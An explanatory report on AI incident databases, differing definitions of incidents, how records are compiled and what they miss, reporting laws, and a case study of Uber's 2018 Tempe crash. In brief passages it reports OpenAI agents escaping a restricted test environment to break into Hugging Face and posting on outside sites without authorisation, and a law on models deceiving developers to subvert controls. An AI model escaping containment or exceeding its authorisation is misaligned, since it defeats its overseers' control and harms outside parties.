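# Using AI incident case studies to revise risk classifications and safety frameworks

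## What AI incidents, risk classifications and safety frameworks are

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system harmed or nearly harmed somebody or something. For example, a driverless car hits a pedestrian, a tax authority's software wrongly flags families for fraud, or a lawyer files a document citing a precedent that a drafting tool made up. Several organisations collect public reports of incidents in databases. Researchers, regulators and AI companies use these cases, one at a time or in bulk, to argue that a list of AI risks is incomplete, that a law regulates a type of system too lightly or too strictly, or that a company's safety rules would not have prevented an incident.

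An incident report is a single account of an incident, such as a news article or a court filing, and one incident can have dozens of reports. A case study examines one incident in detail and in context to learn something that applies beyond that incident.

### Where the practice came from

Commercial aviation supplied the model for AI incident databases. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents and stores each completed investigation with the flight's record in a searchable database. A separate system holds over a million confidential reports from pilots, flight attendants and mechanics, according to *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak's comparison of AI incident databases. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 and partly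 credits incident investigation and reporting for the safety of flying. Their contribution is hard to measure because safety systems and training improved over the same decades.

The other model came from computer security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives every publicly known software vulnerability a number, so that people in different companies know they are discussing the same flaw. The list held 141,076 entries in 2020. Other organisations build on it, for instance by scoring how severe each flaw is.

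McGregor drew on both when he set up the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports. Until then, a few individuals had kept lists of AI failures on Google Docs and GitHub, and McGregor complained that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because there was no shared record of them. The database began at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that technology companies fund and whose board seats are split between companies and civil-society groups. The partnership's members had been unable to agree even on endorsing a Google competition to reduce bias in image recognition, so the database could not offer an official account of each AI failure. Instead, McGregor gave every incident a number, as in the CVE list, attached all the reports he could find, and left it to others to classify them. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing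 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports at the start, partly because people disagreed about how much to blame the technology and how much to blame the humans.

### What counts as an incident

In aviation, an accident involves loss of life or substantial damage, while an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of one. In McGregor's example, a small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew put it out quickly, but an accident if it burns them in the process. An aviation incident is therefore close to what most people would call a near miss. People who work on AI adopted the word without settling whether to keep that meaning.

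Four sets of definitions matter most. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the AIID's current wording. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definitions used by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, which runs a monitor of AI incidents in the news. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition used by AIAAIC, a repository of "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies", and the one in the European Union's AI Act, which covers only a "serious incident".

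| Term | What it covers | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| AIID: incident | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system "implicated" | No |
| OECD: AI incident | Events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Yes |
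| OECD: AI hazard | Events or circumstances that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" | No |
| AIAAIC: incident | A sudden event that becomes public, amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and causes or might cause harm | No |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | A malfunction or other event leading to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law on fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Yes |

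These definitions classify near misses differently. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses Incident 8 in the AIID, "Uber Autonomous Cars Running Red Lights", as its example of an event that would have done harm in different surroundings. The AIID lists it as an incident. Under the OECD's definitions it is a hazard, because Perset and Aranda explicitly place near misses in that category. It probably counts under AIAAIC's wording, though someone has to decide whether a car running a red light is a "disruption". That wording has also varied, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes a version with no clause about potential harm. Under the EU AI Act's wording it is not a serious incident, since nobody was hurt and nothing was seriously damaged. EU law on vehicles is largely separate, so this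 example shows how the Act's definition works, not what duties anyone actually has.

The Uber cars therefore count as AIID incidents but not as OECD incidents. Counting OECD hazards instead does not solve this, because that category also includes risks that have not yet produced any event. The AIID files those risks separately as "issues", such as a paper showing that a type of model is open to some theoretical attack. Paeth and colleagues planned in 2024 to harmonise the AIID's issues with the OECD's hazards, but the October 2026 edition of the editors' guide still has the "issues" category. Even if the AIID renamed it, near misses would still be incidents in the AIID and hazards under the OECD's definitions.

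Even within one database, it can be unclear what counts as a near miss. In their guide for editors, Atherton and McGregor say to record a near miss only when something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot starts to move dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, that is a near miss. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. This rule sensibly keeps out thousands of uneventful shutdowns, but it can be hard to apply because the guide's definition of an AI system can include the human operators. For example, when a safety driver brakes in time, the event could be a near miss or a safeguard working as planned, depending on whether the driver counts as part of the system.

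The definitions also differ in how strong a link they require between the AI and the harm. The AIID's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, and they record allegations without judging whether they are true. An AIID entry is therefore a sourced claim that something happened, and some of these claims will turn out to be wrong.

Much of this variety comes from the definitions' different purposes. A database can include near misses with little downside. The EU definition triggers a legal duty to report, so there is good reason to tie it to identifiable harm. Companies must notify the authorities within 2 days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days of a death and 15 days in other cases. Some laws also require reports before any harm occurs. California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, requires developers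 to report a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition.

### What an incident can be used to change

People who say that an incident "shows the risk categories are wrong" may have any of three quite different things in mind.

One type of classification is a research taxonomy, a set of defined categories that researchers use to code incidents or list risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's taxonomy, for example, has seven risk domains and 24 subdomains. If an incident fits none of them, its maintainers can add a category and publish a new version. This doesn't change anyone's legal duties, but it makes cases coded under the old version harder to compare with cases coded under the new one.

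A legal risk class looks similar but creates legal duties. Under the EU AI Act, software that ranks job applicants is "high-risk", and its provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight, whereas the provider of a spam filter has hardly any duties. Changing the class requires a legal act. One incident record can carry both kinds of label. The MIT AI Risk Repository, for example, classifies AIID incidents by its own taxonomies and by the AI Act's risk levels. But the AI Act label on such a record is a researcher's interpretation of the law and places no new obligation on the company whose product receives it.

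A safety framework is a set of rules that an AI developer writes for itself. It sets out which dangers the developer tracks, the threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to handle in the ordinary way, and the safeguards that then apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" levels for capabilities such as cyberattack, and a model that reaches High needs extra safeguards before release. The company can change these rules itself. The rules classify models by what they could do, so incidents bear on them indirectly, for example when a model below the threshold does something the threshold was meant to catch, or when a required safeguard fails.

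### Causes and harms

Incident taxonomies classify incidents either by how people were harmed or by what caused the harm. The two kinds are easy to confuse because databases apply both to the same incidents.

The best-known taxonomy of harms comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) divides harm into tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, and intangible harm, which usually nobody can observe directly. A broken arm is tangible harm, while the distress of a child who has watched a violent video on YouTube is intangible, and reasonable people will disagree about whether it occurred. The paper also separates harm that happened from harm that might have happened, and it puts near misses in the second category. Incident 8 was a near miss, so it is an "incident"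 in the AIID but a case where harm did not occur in the CSET scheme, which was built for annotating the AIID.

Some taxonomies classify causes. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy records what the system was for (recognising faces, say), what technology it used and which technical fault led to the failure. Coders mark each entry as "known" or "potential". The MIT repository's causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the outcome, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment.

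The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that an AI incident's harms can be easier to classify than its causes. The tax authority used a risk-prediction system that wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, disproportionately immigrant families. A coder can classify much of the harm from newspaper reports, recording debt and lost benefits as tangible financial loss and the disproportionate accusations as unequal treatment. But Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear even when the faulty algorithmic components entered the decision process, and without the system's documentation, a coder has to leave much of the entry on causes marked "potential".

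The AIID deliberately hosts taxonomies of both kinds. Reasonable people will classify the same incident differently, as McGregor (2021) argued in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* when the first CSET scheme went live. Sidhu and colleagues accept such differences in taxonomies but not in definitions. This seems right, because people can use two taxonomies to answer different questions about one incident, while two legal definitions leave a company unsure whether it has to report. A more practical problem is that many incidents haven't been classified. By 2024 the AIID had over 750 incidents, of which 214 were classified under the current CSET taxonomy and 188 under Goals, Methods, and Failures.

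### Why collecting reports is not enough

McGregor expected ordinary users to search the database and learn from past incidents. A product manager planning video recommendations for children would find incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content, and write requirements to prevent a repeat. An official at a social network would search for "translate" and find the case of a man who was arrested after his "good morning" was mistranslated as "attack them". Both could learn from these incidents without knowing the causes, because it is enough to know that such failures can happen.

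AI incident databases are less useful for preventing incidents. Turri and Dzombak compared the fields in three of them and found plenty about sector and location but little about causes, impacts and responses. They also doubt that the approach used in aviation and computer security carries over to AI. Failures in those fields usually trace back to a faulty component that many systems share, so finding it once helps everywhere. AI failures, so far, tend to depend on the particular system and setting, and the system itself changes as its owners retrain it or alter its data. To find the cause, an investigator may need inputs and outputs, training data, and even the model's internal parameters. The databases consist mostly of news articles, which seldom contain any of that. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that the AI databases are modelled on aviation's incident archive but lack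 its investigators.

*Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), presented at a May 2026 workshop of the US standards institute NIST, still lists much the same obstacles and proposes a mandatory federal repository with a channel for anonymous reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), compares four general resources and finds that only the AIID explicitly covers how an agent failed, and only partly, through optional fields. All this is evidence about what the records contain, not about how much engineers learn from them despite these gaps, which is harder to measure.

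Getting from a record like incident 8 to a changed rule therefore takes further work. Somebody has to collect the reports and have some idea of which events go unreported. An investigator then has to establish whether the software or a person was driving when the cars went through the lights. If it was the software, that single case disproves any claim that the system always stops at red. But it takes more evidence to show that another company's cars would do the same, which depends on whether they share the cause, or to estimate how often such failures happen, which requires a count of many incidents and the amount of driving in which they could have occurred. One well-established case may be enough to show that a taxonomy lacks a category. An argument for moving a legal class or a developer's threshold usually also needs grounds for thinking that other systems will fail in the same way,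 and at least a rough idea of how often.

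## How incident reports are collected and what the databases miss

Most records in the AI incident databases start as news stories. Somebody submits the story or software finds it in a news feed, and then an editor or a language model decides whether it describes an incident. Companies see events that never reach the news, and some laws now require them to report the most serious ones to the authorities.

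### From a news story to an AIID record

Anyone can submit a report to the AIID, and humans review it, as McGregor explained in his May 2026 talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. For example, someone could submit a local newspaper article about Incident 1543, in which a Waymo robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026. The submitter enters the article's address, headline, author, publication date and full text, and chooses whether to file it as an incident or an issue. Atherton and McGregor ask submitters to copy the text without rewording it, because the article is the evidence for whatever the AIID's editors later write about the event.

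An editor then checks whether the article describes a specific event, whether it identifies an AI system, whether that system helped to cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether at least one source supports all of this. The ambulance case passes, since Atherton and McGregor ordinarily count interference with an emergency response as an incident. A chatbot outage that thousands of users complain about doesn't pass unless it has serious consequences, such as interrupting emergency care. A leak of staff data from a company's AI programme doesn't pass either if ordinary access controls failed and no AI system contributed.

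Next, the editor searches for an existing record, trying alternative spellings, locations and company names. If a regulator later investigates the obstruction, an editor files the regulator's notice under incident 1543 as a further report or a response. Editors also file lawsuits, recalls and apologies under the original incident, so that an event with a long legal aftermath doesn't look like several events.

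If another Waymo car blocks a different ambulance, that separate event may be a "variant" of incident 1543. A variant must involve the same system, substantially similar causes and substantially similar harm. If the system involved in one event is unknown, or the harm came about in substantially different ways, it is usually safer to link the two as "related incidents", which doesn't imply that they had the same cause. Editors may also give a repeat event its own full record if merging the two would hide different places or different official responses. These rules are sensible, but two careful editors could still count the same events differently.

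For a new incident, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the system. The editor marks unconfirmed claims with words like "reportedly". The incident date is the day of the event if a source gives it, and otherwise the day harm first occurred. If neither is available, the editor uses the date of a lawsuit or investigation, failing that the date of the first public report, and failing that the publication date of the main source. Because the recorded date may not be the day of the event, anyone who needs exact dates has to check the sources.

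The taxonomy labels come last and are optional. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found the basic fields complete in nearly all records but most of the taxonomy fields empty. Some of these gaps are legitimate. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy covers technical failures, so little of it applies to a deepfake scam in which the software worked as intended. Labels also vary between annotators. Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement among annotators using the CSET harm taxonomy but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experience. Searching the AIID by company or product therefore works fairly well, but searching by cause of failure will miss most of the relevant incidents.

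By March 2026 the AIID held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident, according to Krawczyk and colleagues, who took the figures from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. McGregor put the total at 6,173 reports in mid-May. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that editors added another 148 incidents from May to July, the last numbered 1618. That number is higher than the count of incidents because the AIID retires a number when its editors find that two records describe the same event.

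### Letting software read the news

AIAAIC works much like the AIID. It accepts submissions from the public, and people curate the entries by hand. The OECD's monitor is automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the method that the monitor has used since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a commercial news service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events that Event Registry has tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day.
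2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models repeat this for the individual articles, this time using the full text. If the articles disagree with the event's label, the most common label among them wins. An "incident" becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard.
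4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as country and type of harm. It uses three articles from different outlets, which the software picks by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
5. The software compares the new summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and o3-mini decides whether any of them describe the same event.

Using two models saves money, since the cheaper one handles most of the news. The vote among articles helps when one article is misleading. It helps less with systematic mistakes, because the same models read all the articles and will probably misread them in the same way. The vote also makes the label depend on press coverage. If most outlets write about what might happen next, a harmful event could be labeled a hazard.

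The monitor collects articles for four days after an event, when coverage usually peaks. The OECD warns that the monitor is likely to record later articles as separate events. A court ruling two years after a crash could therefore appear as a new incident, whereas an AIID editor would add it to the record of the crash.

In mid-September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards. Each record includes a machine-written explanation of its label, which makes some errors easy to find. One record combined a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, though the two have little in common except OpenAI. The Monitor probably also split one company report into two records, dated 10 and 11 September, which both cover misuse of Anthropic's models by groups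 including one in Yemen.

The monitor also classifies a very wide range of reports as hazards. Of the 16 records at the top of that list, eight were hazards, and six of those were warnings, debates or plans. In one, the head of the Australian bank ANZ warned that AI might lead to job cuts. In another, the US Air Force planned to deploy combat drones. Only one of the eight resembles what most people would call a near miss. In that case, police stopped an Argentine teenager who had used ChatGPT to plan a school attack.

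This makes it hard to compare the OECD's total with the AIID's, which is less than a tenth the size. The OECD's methodology page also gives two conflicting rates for new records, about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards a day. The current method dates from November 2024, and 30 a day since then would come to more than 20,000, which is more than the whole list contains. Perhaps the higher figure describes a busy period, or counts events before the software groups them. The OECD's list is better for finding events that the AIID lacks than for counting, and anyone who takes a case from it should read the underlying articles first.

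### Where one incident ends

Human editors avoid mistakes like the OpenAI merger, but they still have to decide what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues, who worked on the AIID, searched its records for ones that were hard to handle under the editing rules.

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, it is unclear exactly when the faulty algorithm came into use or when the harm stopped. Families were left with debts, and the authorities took many children into foster care. A database editor could record the scandal as one incident or as thousands, one for each family. A single record shows that the cases share a cause, but the scandal then counts the same as one family's wrongful bill.

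Disinformation campaigns raise the same problem. A campaign consists of many posts and videos, and journalists often describe it without detailing each one. The AIID has a record for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, and broader records for Russian campaigns. Under the October 2026 guide, editors can create both kinds of record if the smaller event has, for example, its own date, victim or consequence, but they should not create one for every post. Having both kinds keeps the details searchable, but anyone counting incidents could count the Zelenska video twice.

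Repeated incidents are also difficult to record. A chatbot with millions of users can make the same false statement to thousands of them, even if it rarely makes that kind of mistake. The AIID introduced variants to handle such repetition, but identifying a variant requires enough technical detail to show that the causes match, and that detail is often missing. US regulators opened one investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, and Paeth and colleagues point out that such reports can group crashes together without providing a way to tell them apart.

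Some harms affect society without clearly affecting any particular person. In incident 348, YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the election, but it is unclear whether any single viewer was harmed. The AIID records such cases, though Paeth and colleagues concede that these are among the hardest to analyse or compare.

Finally, some facts can never be recovered. Outsiders may not know which version of a model was running, and sometimes the company doesn't know either, because it kept no logs or a customer had changed the system. The AIID's test also depends on whether the harm would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps, and that databases should record uncertainty openly, as the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy does with its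 "known" and "potential" labels. This seems right, though it helps only if people who use the data keep those labels in their counts.

### Reports to authorities

Laws can require companies to disclose information that journalists can't get. The EU AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authorities, depending on the harm. In the European Commission's template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, a company first reports what went wrong and the probable cause, then gives the definitive root cause in a final report. This is reasonable, since few engineers could find the root cause of a failure in two days. But the template doesn't specify whether companies should report the incident's end date as the day they fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. It also focuses on harm to users, so it fits badly with cases like the Dutch scandal, where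 the victims weren't the ones using the software.

These deadlines probably don't bind most companies yet. They come from Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk systems. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028. General-purpose models that pose what the Act calls "systemic risk" fall under separate rules, and the Commission has published a template for reporting serious incidents involving them.

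California's SB 53 already applies, but only to developers of the most advanced models, who must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Besides the deception clause described earlier, the definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers loss of control of a model and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but these events count only if somebody dies or is hurt.

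The break-in at Hugging Face shows how narrow this is. According to the OECD's record, OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted environment during internal security tests and exploited a vulnerability to break into another company's systems. The record mentions no deaths or injuries, so the loss-of-control clause would not apply. The deception clause might, but only if the agents deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls, the test was not designed to elicit that behaviour, and the episode materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Each of these conditions is open to dispute, but an AIID editor could open a record without settling any of them.

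New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition. An earlier version set a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The current definition is still much narrower than a proposal, which Sidhu and colleagues attribute to Dixon and Frase, to make companies report every incident and near miss. Reporting everything would help authorities notice small harms that add up, but it would also create far more work for companies and for the officials who read the reports.

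The AIID's editors work from public documents, so a confidential report to an authority will appear in the database only if the authority, the company or a journalist makes it public. The OECD plans to add decisions by regulators and courts to its monitor, along with a form that anyone can use to submit incidents.

Companies also disclose incidents voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked people, some of them linked to states, from using its models to work on biological weapons, missile guidance and cyberattacks. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, since it happened in private conversations with the models. But companies choose what to disclose and when. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had posted on outside websites without authorisation, but the OECD's record describes the disclosure as delayed.

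McGregor argues that accident reports are politically difficult to collect because a record that helps an engineer improve a product can also help somebody sue its maker. He thinks security problems are commercially simpler because companies already collaborate on them. If he is right, voluntary disclosures will overrepresent attacks by outsiders and underrepresent ordinary malfunctions. OpenAI's disclosure about its own agents is a counterexample, though the victim was another company, which would have made it difficult to stay silent.

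### What goes unrecorded, and how to notice

AIID editors know that English-language news and wealthy countries are overrepresented in their database. Fake videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local news there and then work backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Similar incidents are probably missing for many countries whose local news nobody has searched, since Kosovo is unlikely to have had a tenth of the world's AI incidents. One sign of a search like Atherton's is a run of consecutive incident numbers from one country with dates spread over many months. Researchers can also check a country's coverage by searching a week or two of news in the local language and counting how many of the incidents they find are already in the database.

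Slow harms are harder to find than sudden ones, partly because of how the databases define incidents. AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden" event. The AIID requires an event that editors can trace, so it treats a study showing that a hiring tool rejects more women as an issue rather than an incident until somebody identifies the particular decisions or group of applicants affected. The OECD's four-day window works better for a crash than for a policy that hurts people over several years.

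Of the 148 new incidents, Atherton classes 27 as scams and 18 as involving robots, vehicles and other physical systems, but only 5 as involving employment, pricing or profiling and 8 as involving public authorities, civil rights or automated institutional decisions. He warns against reading these figures as frequencies. Still, the systems in the last two groups make decisions about enormous numbers of people, so 13 incidents in three months looks low. Users can check for missing incidents by looking for court cases, audits and official inquiries on the same subject. They should also compare the date of an incident with the date of its entry. One of the five employment, pricing or profiling incidents, a claim that pricing software helped Californian petrol stations to coordinate higher prices, is dated June 2022 but entered the AIID about four years later.

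Famous products are easier to report on and to search for. Of the 11 new incidents that Atherton groups under chatbots and violence, self-harm or other personal risks, at least eight involve ChatGPT or GPT-4o, one of the models behind it. This may partly reflect ChatGPT's popularity. But AIID editors aren't allowed to guess the developer when a source doesn't name it, so an incident involving an obscure or unidentified product doesn't count towards any company's total. Before comparing companies, database users should check how many similar incidents have no named developer. If there are many, a company's low total may only mean that reporters seldom identified its product.

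Press attention also changes over time. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's records into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some is growing relative to the rest, while coverage of others is intermittent or declining. A theme's share can fall because journalists have lost interest in it or found more dramatic stories. To tell whether the harm itself has declined, a user needs a source that doesn't depend on the news, such as complaints to a regulator.

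Events inside companies are probably the largest gap, and nobody outside those companies can measure it. Incident 1471, in which an AI agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't authorised to see it, is in the AIID only because somebody made it public. Similar events that don't lead to a leak or a lawsuit don't appear in the database. Users can check where reports of a given type of incident usually come from. If nearly all known internal failures come from leaks, court documents and a handful of companies that publish reports, the absence of other companies is little evidence of their safety.

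Companies don't see everything either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. These were production incidents, and many such faults would probably count as routine outages under the AIID's rules, so the figure doesn't show what share of harm goes unnoticed. But monitors should be good at catching faults in a cloud service, because these tend to show up in the company's own measurements. They may not flag a discriminatory decision or dangerous advice. A company may depend even more on complaints to find such cases, and if it makes complaining difficult, its internal records could be nearly as incomplete as the public ones.

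## Establishing what happened in a single incident

To turn a database record into a case study, an investigator has to decide which events belong to the case, put them in order, check where each fact comes from and test competing explanations against the evidence.

The fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, is a good case to practise on because its public record is unusually full. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The crash isn't evidence of how driverless cars behave today. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's sensor data, cabin video, phone records and interviews, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes them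 in detail. The board doesn't assign blame, and people suing for damages can't use its reports as evidence. That probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, since, as McGregor points out, a record of an accident can help somebody sue.

### From a report to a case study

The investigator first sets the boundaries of the case. The Tempe crash could begin 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car's radar detected Herzberg, or about 39 minutes earlier, when the car left Uber's garage for public roads. It could also begin in autumn 2017, when Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. An investigator won't find a cause that lies outside the boundaries. A sensible approach is to start narrow and widen the case whenever something inside it depends on an earlier decision. For example, Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off during the crash because Uber had arranged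 for it to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving, so that decision belongs in the case too.

Next comes a timeline. This one combines the car's data with the cabin video:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 44 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | |
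| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object, not moving | |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Reclassifies her as a vehicle, not moving | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, not moving | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's path; plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path; holds off braking for one second | |
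| about 1 | | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | | Brakes |

The software predicted where an object would go partly from its earlier positions. But each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. As a result, it tracked her for about four seconds without predicting that she would walk in front of the car. By the time it did, avoiding her required braking harder than Uber's automatic braking limit of 0.71 g. In such emergencies the software waited one second, in case of a false alarm or so that the operator could take over, but it didn't alert the operator when that second began.

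A timeline like this still needs interpreting. The car had started slowing for a right turn on its route, so the drop of almost 6 mph before impact doesn't show that it was reacting to Herzberg. The NTSB couldn't tell whether the gradual slowdown planned in the last 0.2 seconds had begun before the operator took the wheel.

The investigator should also grade each fact by its source. The operator told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse, and that just before the crash she was using the car's tablet, as her job required. But the cabin video shows her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the trip. The tablet logged no input from her in the last 19 minutes, and her streaming account played a television show throughout the drive. It was reasonable to trust these automatic records over her statement, because she had a lot to lose. But the phone was outside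 the camera's view, so the conclusion that she was watching the show is still an inference, though a strong one.

Automatic records can also mislead. Herzberg appears in the forward-facing camera footage only about two seconds before impact, so a viewer could conclude that no driver would have seen her in time. NTSB investigators went to the road at the same time of night and found that they could see considerably further than the footage suggests. From 637 feet away, a police officer driving at 5 mph saw a colleague who was standing in for Herzberg. The officer presumably knew to expect somebody there, so this test is better evidence that Herzberg was visible than of when an ordinary driver would have noticed her.

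For incidents with less documentation, the "known" and "potential" labels of the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy are a simple way to grade facts by certainty. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor ask annotators to link each suggested cause to the passage that supports it and to explain their choice of label in a comment. Anyone who disagrees with a label can then check the passage. Experts who tried this on about 12% of the AIID used the two labels about equally often.

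### Testing rival explanations

Before settling on an explanation, the investigator lists the alternatives and the evidence that would rule each one out. The NTSB's findings allow such a list for Tempe:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that could rule it out | What the NTSB found |
|---|---|---|
| It was too dark to see Herzberg | Sight lines and lighting at the same time of night | A clear view for the last 5.6 seconds and enough street lighting |
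| The operator was busy with the tablet | The tablet's log | No input in the last 19 minutes |
| The operator was tired | Interviews, phone records and work records | A seven-hour opportunity to sleep on the morning of the crash, after her previous shift |
| Drugs or alcohol impaired the operator | A blood test | No test, but a police specialist examined her and saw no grounds for one |
| The sensors or brakes failed | Fault logs and a mechanical inspection | No relevant faults |

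The NTSB rejected all five, but the evidence was stronger for some than for others. It excluded mechanical failure by inspecting the car, but excluded drugs and alcohol largely on one police officer's judgment, because nobody took a blood sample. Uber's policy required a drug test after a crash, but the operator's supervisor came to the scene and never asked for one. A case study should record this difference in evidence instead of listing both as "ruled out".

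Many facts that remain after this process are background. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a handbook chapter on accidents in high-technology systems, uses counterfactual reasoning to separate causes from background. The investigator asks whether the accident would still have happened if one fact had been different. For instance, the operator had a speeding ticket from 2016, but nothing suggests that the crash depended on it.

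The driver was distracted, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive one would "likely" have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from where it hit Herzberg. At 44 mph, it needed about 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking. The NTSB therefore calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. The NTSB was right to say "likely", since nobody can observe what an attentive driver would have done.

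### Three methods and three causes

Even investigators who agree on all these facts can name different causes, depending on the method they use.

A fault tree starts with the harmful event and works backwards. CSIRO's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, recommends it as a top-down way to analyse the root causes of AI risks. The analyst joins conditions with AND if the event needed all of them, and with OR if any one would have been enough. The top of a tree for Tempe could look like this:

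*Collision = Herzberg is in the car's path AND Uber's software doesn't avoid her AND the operator doesn't avoid her AND Volvo's emergency braking doesn't avoid her*

Since AND joins all four conditions, removing any one of them would have prevented the collision. Analysts mostly use fault trees in advance, to find combinations of failures that could cause an accident. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies a formal theory of causation so that analysts can also use the trees to explain an accident afterwards.

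The fault tree highlights the missing emergency braking. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly. The lesson is to keep an independent safety system running alongside experimental software. Uber had switched Volvo's system off partly because its radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and left Volvo's braking on.

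Each AND or OR in the tree is a claim that needs evidence. Uber's software failed to predict Herzberg's path partly because it discarded her earlier positions and partly because it didn't allow for jaywalking. It isn't clear whether fixing only one of these problems would have been enough, because Uber's later simulation used a new version of the software and didn't test the changes separately.

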